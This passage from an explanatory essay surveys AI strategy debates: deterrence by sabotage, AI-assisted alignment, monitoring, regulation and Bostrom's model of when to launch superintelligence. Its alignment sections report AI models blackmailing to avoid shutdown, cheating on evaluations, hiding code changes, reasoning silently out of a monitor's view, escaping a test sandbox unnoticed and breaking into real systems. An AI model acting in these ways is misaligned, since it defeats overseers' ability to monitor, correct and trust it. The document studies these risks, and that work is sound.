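In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to prevent a capability rather than punish an attack. A country that wants to disable a project doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. It also doesn't matter much if nobody can trace the sabotage, since developers who expect it from someone may still hold back. This answers several of the criticisms in the table, but not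 the problem that the punishment would itself be the first attack, which also weakens Plan A's threat to destroy data centres.

### Where would the line be?

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning an activity that would justify sabotage. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than helping human researchers. This feedback loop could produce an intelligence explosion.

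MIRI objects that this line comes too late, because a rival that waited for full automation might have very little time left. It also worries about "salami slicing", where a country advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. AI research already advances in small steps like these. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code under human direction, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell exactly when that direction had become a formality. Drawing the line at a model's abilities would not solve the problem, since even its developers find those hard to predict, and they can grow considerably after training.

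Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to respond. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact boundary. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the power grid to test where that limit lies. If talks failed to make a boundary clear, a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

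The power grid example is only partly reassuring. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to draw a response, but everyone would notice a blackout. With AI, a government might be unsure both where the line was and whether its rival had crossed it. Early sabotage could make the line clearer, but it would do little to show whether a rival had crossed it, and it might lead the rival to hide its work.

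Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to know the line has been crossed. To get inspectors in, it might have to threaten something else the rival values, which would look a lot like blackmail. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but banning them would give up many of AI's benefits and turn deterrence into something close to a halt to AI development.

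### Would sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model, repair equipment or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises known to MIRI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. This pattern is plausible, though the exercises were few and the players were not real governments.

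The prospect of a delay may not deter a country that hopes to win permanent dominance. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues point out that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so a determined government might as well try. They doubt that either power could hit hundreds of targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other and is prone to misread what it sees. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits deterrence with slowing both sides, but warns that the balance would become dangerously unstable if defences improved until only military attacks could work.

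Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself causes much of this instability. Bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without a theory of deterrence, and a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war to losing its independence. Clear warnings and small first steps would give leaders choices short of war. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. A country that insisted on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions.

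They are right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM. But a government that followed their advice would prepare attacks and leave its own data centres vulnerable to attack, so it should compare the plan with other ways of making the race less dangerous. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States keeps up technologically and makes its infrastructure harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient to discourage conflict, without holding back American progress.

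MAIM needs data centres to stay visible and exposed, while Mazarr wants some of them hidden, scattered and protected. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate. If that is right, resilience would give governments time to adapt. But if automated research could turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority, protected data centres would make the leader harder to stop, and governments might break a promise not to attack as soon as they had good evidence of what was happening.

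It isn't clear that Beijing expects such a leap. Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which the use of AI matters as much as having the best model. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) mentions that China's state security minister recently wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government can worry about hacking without believing it is about to lose its independence.

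In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the odds that Chinese sabotage would hold back an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The result would be 51% if each figure were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when a strategy depends on several governments reacting as expected.

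### A standoff or a route to an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements that each can verify. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. Spying and threats would come first, followed by talks about red lines, then inspections and finally an enforceable agreement. Delaney thinks China could make this easier by limiting its own AI, since a government frightened enough to attack would probably accept the same limits as its rival.

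Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss a joint off-switch, which would give several states a shared power to stop dangerous projects. A government could then stop a project through an agreed procedure instead of a cyberattack or missile strike. If any one member could use the switch alone, none would have to rely on the others' judgement, but a member could shut down a rival's AI during an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring every member's consent would give each one a veto, the same problem that weakens surprise inspections in the draft halt treaty.

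Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a simpler first step. States would publicly agree to punish anyone who broke an AI agreement, with penalties larger than the cheater's gains. But a country with superintelligence might be too strong to punish. Part of Manheim's answer is that states would also use the agreement to tell the future AI how people wanted it to remedy the cheating that created it. This could work only if the AI cared what people wanted.

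Threats could also make an agreement harder to reach. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American voters might see negotiating under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. The United States could instead protect and conceal its AI projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination on red lines. It would keep an American victory possible, but give up the visibility that a later agreement would need.

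### Sabotage by one side only

A leading country could also use sabotage to stay ahead and gain time for safety work, as the United States does in Plan B of *AI 2040*. Plan B doesn't need China's consent, an agreed red line or a treaty. It would suit a leader who thinks American developers are careful but need more time.

Under MAIM, a country can remove the reason to attack it by giving up its dangerous project, but under Plan B, stopping would not make China safe, so China would have strong reason to hide its projects and strike back. Delaney expects a country that sabotaged a rival while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation. If the rival sabotaged it in return, both might slow down, as in the exercises MIRI describes, and the leader would gain some time but not necessarily a larger lead.

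Hendrycks and colleagues reject comparisons between their proposal, MAIM, and a "pivotal act", a drastic move by a single actor that would prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. MAIM is supposed to leave several powers able to restrain one another. But if sabotage ruined a training run in Shanghai, Chinese officials could not tell from the damage whether the United States wanted both countries to stop or only China. American officials could show that they meant both by accepting the same limits at home and letting Chinese inspectors check.

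## What can be done without an international agreement?

A company or government can also try to reduce the danger without attacking a rival or waiting for one to sign an agreement. On the light-touch path, safety depends on private developers' own precautions, society's defences and ordinary law. The world will probably end up on this path if the other strategies fail, so even people who favour a treaty have reason to care how well the light-touch path works.

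People who favor acting without an international agreement expect very different futures. Some think superintelligence is near and want the leading company to use its head start to make the technology safe. Supporters of defensive acceleration want to make the world harder to attack, whoever builds the most capable AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

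### Asking AI to help align AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the case for a careful leading company in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). If such a company got several months ahead, it could put its first roughly human-level AIs to work on alignment. If alignment proved too hard, the same AIs might produce demonstrations of danger that persuaded others to slow down. Karnofsky disclosed his marriage to the president of Anthropic as a conflict of interest.

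Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes the sequence in more detail. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

1. Developers train a model and try to align it.
2. They test it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier version and train it again.
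4. Once a model passes, they put it to work under monitoring, and return to step 3 if anything looks wrong.
5. Copies of the model then research how to align its more capable successors.

The last step is safe only if the developers are right to trust the AI helping them. If it is misaligned, it could sabotage the research in ways they fail to notice, and its successors would then be misaligned too.

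A model that passes the tests may still be quite likely to be misaligned if training rarely produces aligned models. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass, and the tests catch 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 50 aligned models and 5 misaligned ones would pass, so about 9% of the models that passed would be misaligned. But if only a tenth of attempts succeed, 10 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones would pass the same tests, and the company would be trusting a misaligned helper nearly half the time. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

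Repeated attempts can also make the tests less reliable, because developers who keep changing the training until the warnings stop may end up with a model that has learned to avoid setting them off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that training a model against its monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour. Anthropic's essay suggests that a full set of excellent tests might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, while two or three tests might fail after a handful.

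The essay says these methods probably won't work on AI that reasons much better than people, but the hope is that human-level AI will have found better ones by then. That depends on how much of this AI's time companies devote to alignment instead of more profitable work. The discussion of *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* considers a company that always spends 5% of its resources on alignment. Its alignment workforce would become more capable as the problem got harder, which might be enough. But the other 95% would become more capable too, so the result depends on whether alignment is harder to speed up than the company's other work.

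### Is this plan on track?

AI systems can already do some useful alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

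These problems had good public tests, so Claude could tell when it was making progress. The harder parts of alignment have no such tests, and an AI working on them could make mistakes that no one notices. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The AI might also cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that cheats may appear to have solved a task when it has exploited a flaw in the test.

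Developers can reduce some misbehaviour through better training. In 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

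The researchers' most efficient training data was quite unlike the test, consisting of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth of the text needed to reach that level using dilemmas like those in the test. The model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had made it look safer without improving its results on separate audits. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

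Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the text a model is trained on before alignment training affects what it learns from that training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Developers can use this to shape a model's values, but it also means that good examples alone don't determine what a model learns.

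Alignment training still often fails to carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After developers had largely stopped models from resorting to blackmail in simulated workplaces, Anthropic researchers tested agents in other simulated workplaces and found them altering records and hiding a code change. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but was still very worried about later ones.

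The news about monitoring is worse. A comment on *What's the short timeline plan?* argued that if the first AI to speed up alignment research reasoned honestly in readable text, monitoring would very likely stop it from scheming successfully. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that monitoring was getting harder, in some respects faster than AISI had anticipated.

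According to AISI measurements reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This undermines an assumption in *Putting up Bumpers* that a model trying to evade detection could do little more silent reasoning than models could when the paper was written.

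AISI also told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). These figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The test doesn't measure how often the model would try to escape without being told to.

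Good behaviour in a test of a model's character is weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere when the model considers that it might be in a test. In one of AISI's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility 96% of the time.

One response is to read a model's internal activity directly. Researchers once hoped to explain everything that happens inside a model, but Google DeepMind's team had moved away from that aim by late 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards tools that could help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in its monitors, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

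Several models also caused real incidents during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

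Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In one of AISI's own tests, agents that had deliberately been given internet access took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, limited internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing about two months later.

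Developers are getting better at fixing problems they can measure, but models are becoming harder to monitor. This weakens a plan that relies on trial and error, because developers can go back and try again only if they notice that something is wrong. The incidents were recoverable, which supports the plan, but the models involved were not trying to sabotage alignment research.

### Why long chains of conditions are fragile

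Under Google DeepMind's safety plan, developers try to align the model and, as a second line of defence, limit its access and monitor it as they would an untrusted employee. The plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later research. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reports that Google offered the plan as a starting point for discussion.

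Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, thinks this is the best plan from any leading AI company, but counts at least eight conditions that must all hold:

1. AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. There is enough time to develop protections once new abilities appear.
3. Someone can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when they exist.
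5. The AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or people can spot its misalignment, or its work is safe anyway.
6. Google gives enough computing power to alignment research.
7. An AI capable enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each had a 95% chance, the result would be about 66%, and at 80% it would be about 17%. A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than succeed even if each part of it will probably work.

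But these conditions are not independent. If AI improves gradually, developers will probably have more time to respond and find it easier to recognise dangerous abilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a forgiving world, in which each condition has a 98% chance of holding, and a 20% chance of an unforgiving one, in which each has only a 58% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight hold rises to about 68%. Without knowing how the conditions are related, we can conclude from eight 90% estimates only that the plan's chance of success is between 20% and 90%.

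Meeting some conditions may also make others harder to meet. For example, a more capable helper is more likely to solve alignment, but also more likely to be dangerous. If one condition fails, Google might notice and change its plan, so the 43% is not an estimate of humanity's chance of survival. *On Google's Safety Plan* argues that Google should decide in advance how it would respond to a sudden jump in ability, including who could stop the work. Shah and colleagues assume there will be no such jump, though they allow for very fast progress in small steps.

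Dickens wants plans with several separate routes to success, so that one can work if another's assumptions are wrong. If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of working, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But if all three depend on reading an AI's reasoning, they may fail together, and in the worst case the chance stays at 40%. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, backups are less useful, although a plan that needs all of them to hold is safer than it looks.

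Karnofsky lists alignment research, safety standards, a careful leading company and better protection against theft, each of which could help somewhat even if the others went badly. Some combinations work less well, since a company that speeds up to stay ahead may make it harder to arrange a halt to AI development. Dickens thinks the halt that Barnett and Scher propose depends on fewer conditions than any other strategy, though one of them is that the major powers agree.

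### Strengthening the world's defences

Defensive acceleration is a strategy that does not depend on anyone aligning superintelligence. In cybersecurity, defenders could use new AI models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Shah and colleagues include this in Google's plan, giving the rapid repair of critical infrastructure as an example. Defenders may not have long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A company can fix a website in hours, but a hospital may need much longer to update old equipment without interrupting treatment.

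In biology, Buterin and others favour cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevented 70% of infections would bring that down to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Cleaner air works even against many airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. But cities would need years to refit their buildings, and cleaner air might not stop a disease that spread some other way.

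Governments can also defend public institutions by making voting systems harder to hack, preparing for long power cuts, and hiring people who understand AI well enough to question its makers. Buterin also wants to spread these defensive capabilities widely, so that people do not depend on one powerful protector. Spreading them reduces the risk of lock-in more than a single national project would.

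Most of these measures are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives, and a country can adopt them without a rival's agreement. They work best against criminals, terrorists and relatively weak AI systems. They would be much less useful against a superintelligence that could find attacks nobody had prepared for, although good defences might delay it long enough for people to notice. They could also lose their value if a company gave the AI control of the systems they protect.

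### What if AI is a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the world is facing this kind of emergency. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, even if researchers invent new methods quickly.

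They also distinguish intelligence from power, since an AI may be very good at planning but still need money, equipment or permission to carry out its plans. They expect people to keep control with familiar methods, such as audits, restricted access and systems that shut down safely after a fault. They doubt that AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of these.

This leads them to prefer resilience (limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly) to restriction. They give the example of a model that writes a persuasive email but cannot determine whether the user is advertising a product or committing fraud. Email filters and banks have more context, so they are often better placed to stop the crime. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power in them and make everyone more vulnerable to their mistakes.

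The argument depends heavily on institutions having time to learn from small failures before large ones become possible, and on AI not gaining dangerous power faster than people give it responsibilities. The events of 2026 partly fit this view. Ordinary security measures could have prevented several of the testing incidents, and both Anthropic and AISI tightened their security afterwards.

But AI development may be an exception to slow adoption. A hospital has to convince doctors and regulators before it relies on a new model, while an AI company can use one in its own research the same day. The obstacles that slow AI's spread would also slow defences, since a hospital that takes years to adopt an AI assistant may take just as long to replace its vulnerable computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is sensible if dangerous abilities develop over decades, but if they could emerge inside one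 company within months, limits on development are needed as well as resilience.

### What could governments stop?

Some governments have begun to intervene. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

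Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has delayed its requirements for high-risk AI, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants.

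| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-release access | Voluntary on paper | Nothing by itself, though officials can use other powers to delay or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Models the government finds dangerous, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The release of an advanced model without approval |
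| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond a limit the government sets |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The sale or use of high-risk systems that break the rules |

Rules about releasing models can prevent some misuse, but they may apply too late to prevent loss of control. A company could use an unreleased model to automate its research, or the model could escape during a test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks are now emerging during development. AISI is working with companies on better practices but does not seek to make them compulsory.

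The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. That could be a year or more too late if Amodei is right about how soon AI agents might be able to take over the internet, so Congress would need to give the regulator some emergency powers from the first day.

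## How long would it be worth waiting?

Most of the strategies are meant to give alignment research more time. A careful leader might gain some months, Plan A about a decade and a halt several decades. But during any delay, about 170,000 people would die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent many of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long people alive today should want to wait if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives.

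Bostrom compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. A better surgeon may be available next year, though the patient might not live that long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

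### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now then gives the average person a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives 40. Launching now gives the higher life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

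The 97% figure is the break-even point in a very simple model. Someone facing exactly that risk would gain nothing by launching, and someone facing a 90% risk would do far better to wait if the risk were falling. Similarly, a patient can reasonably prefer a very dangerous operation to none and still refuse to have it today. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

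The break-even risk also depends on what superintelligence could do for medicine. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would fall to 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60). Unequal access would have a smaller effect. If half the population got 1,400 years and the other half kept their 40, the average would be 720 years and the break-even risk would still be about 94%.

### When to stop waiting

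The next model allows for delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% today, and safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 70 years of life to the average person (0.05 × 1,400). That person also lives through the year of waiting, for a total gain of 71 years.

But in Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a 50% chance of living another 1,400 years. The average loss is 17.5 years per person (1/40 × 0.5 × 1,400). Waiting is still clearly better.

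Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the risk falls. At 10%, another year of research lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so waiting gains 15 years and loses 31.5. The best time to launch is when the gain and the loss are equal.

To find it, let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, m1 the death rate after a successful launch, k the rate at which research reduces the risk, and r the risk that remains. Average life after a successful launch is 1 ÷ m1. Another year of waiting gains k × r ÷ m1, plus the year itself, and costs m0 × (1 − r) ÷ m1. Setting these equal and solving for r gives the risk at which to launch:

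r = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, this is about 19%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far (ln(0.50 ÷ 0.194) ÷ 0.1). The formula in Bostrom's appendix is equivalent, but his table gives 9.4 years because he treats the 10% as the total fall over a year, which corresponds to a k of about 0.105. The table also contains an error. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is about 31.

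Launching a few years before or after the best date is only slightly worse. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to several launch dates, assuming an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Launch after | Chance of catastrophe | People alive today who die before launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 30% | 12% | 875 years |
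| 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 39% | 813 years |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 63% | 537 years |

The third column shows the harm from delay most directly. By the time the risk has fallen below 1%, nearly two-thirds of the people included in the model have died, and the average person would have done better with an immediate launch at 50% risk.

However, these death rates are too high for the first few decades. In a world of a little over eight billion people, 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the population a year. The model assumes 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time instead of concentrating them in old age. With 0.75% in the formula, the risk at launch falls to about 6% and the wait grows to about 21 years. Today's population would die at a rising rate as it aged, so the best wait should be between 9 and 21 years. The simplification therefore makes Bostrom's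 results favor launching earlier than his own assumptions about lifespans justify.

Unlike extra time, faster safety research can reduce both the wait and the risk. If k doubled to 0.2, the best wait would fall from 9.5 years to 7.7, and the risk at launch from 19% to 11%. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and pointless if it is very slow, because people would die faster than the risk fell. The best wait is longest when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

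### How much is a distant year worth?

The calculations so far count a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and an ordinary 40 years counts as about 18. The break-even risk in the now-or-never model then falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the case for accepting a very high risk comes from centuries of life that a person with this discount rate barely values.

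Life after a successful launch might also be better, in which case people would lose more by waiting. But even an infinitely good future would not always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 10% a year, waiting is better if the risk is above about 34%, because research then improves the odds of reaching that future faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

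Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet.

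The table shows how these changes affect Bostrom's recommended wait when the initial risk is 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, with life twice as good after launch | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
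| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

People with quite different values should choose nearly the same launch date if research reduces the risk quickly, but if it makes little or no progress, the best choice can range from launching at once to never launching. Nobody has measured how quickly alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and someone who thinks today's methods can't work would put the rate close to zero.

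### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Until the system exists, the risk falls by 5% a year, to about 39%. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, to about 27%, and 25% a year for the next year, to about 20%. After that, it falls by only 5% a year again. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the faster decline ends.

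If the developers could also choose how quickly to build the system, their best choice in the model would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but five years sooner.

The recommendation to hurry depends on a burst of safety progress that he assumes rather than derives from evidence. Claude's success with well-defined alignment problems makes some acceleration plausible. But in the model, the system is also harmless until launch, whereas the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. A system that can help solve alignment may be dangerous before anyone decides to deploy it.

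Someone must also be able to pause at the right moment. By most estimates, a pause of 1.3 years is longer than the American lead over China. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

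He is warier of broader or earlier pauses. People might conclude that an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI work into secret military projects. AI progress might be more explosive when it resumed, as Davidson fears under Plan A. A temporary ban might also become permanent. If leaders were always fairly young and healthy, each new group could have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

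### Letting tests set the date

Developers could also decide when to launch by testing the system instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the system's initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developers don't know which, and they consider each equally likely, so the average is 50%. They run a new test each time research has reduced the risk by a fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its risk at that moment.

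Even a crude test like this is informative. If developers ran one at the start and the system passed, their average estimate of the risk would fall from 50% to about 20%, because dangerous systems usually fail. If the system failed, the estimate would rise to about 80%.

Tests can make the best average pause longer or shorter. In a scenario where the system is five years away and research progresses at 10% a year until then, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where the system already exists, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still benefit on balance, because developers launch sooner when the system looks safe and wait longer when it doesn't.

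All of this assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. But a misaligned system could pass by recognising the test and behaving well, and Claude Mythos 5.2 already often considers that it might be in a test. If every misaligned system could pass every test, a pass would be no evidence of alignment, and developers who treated it as evidence would launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

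### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question about prosperity in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simple model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction. People choose how many years to use it before stopping for good and keeping the standard of living they have reached.

One more year raises consumption by 10% but exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death. People should therefore stop once they value life at more than ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of losing it then outweighs the 10% gain. Jones starts from a value of about six times. That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

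How quickly this happens depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In that case, 40 years of growth at 10% raises consumption about 55-fold and the value of life from six to ten, and people accept a total extinction risk of about one in three (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 3, extra consumption loses its value much faster as people get richer, and they stop after about two and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 2%. With higher coefficients they accept even less risk. The dangers and the technology are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how much a rich person gains by becoming richer.

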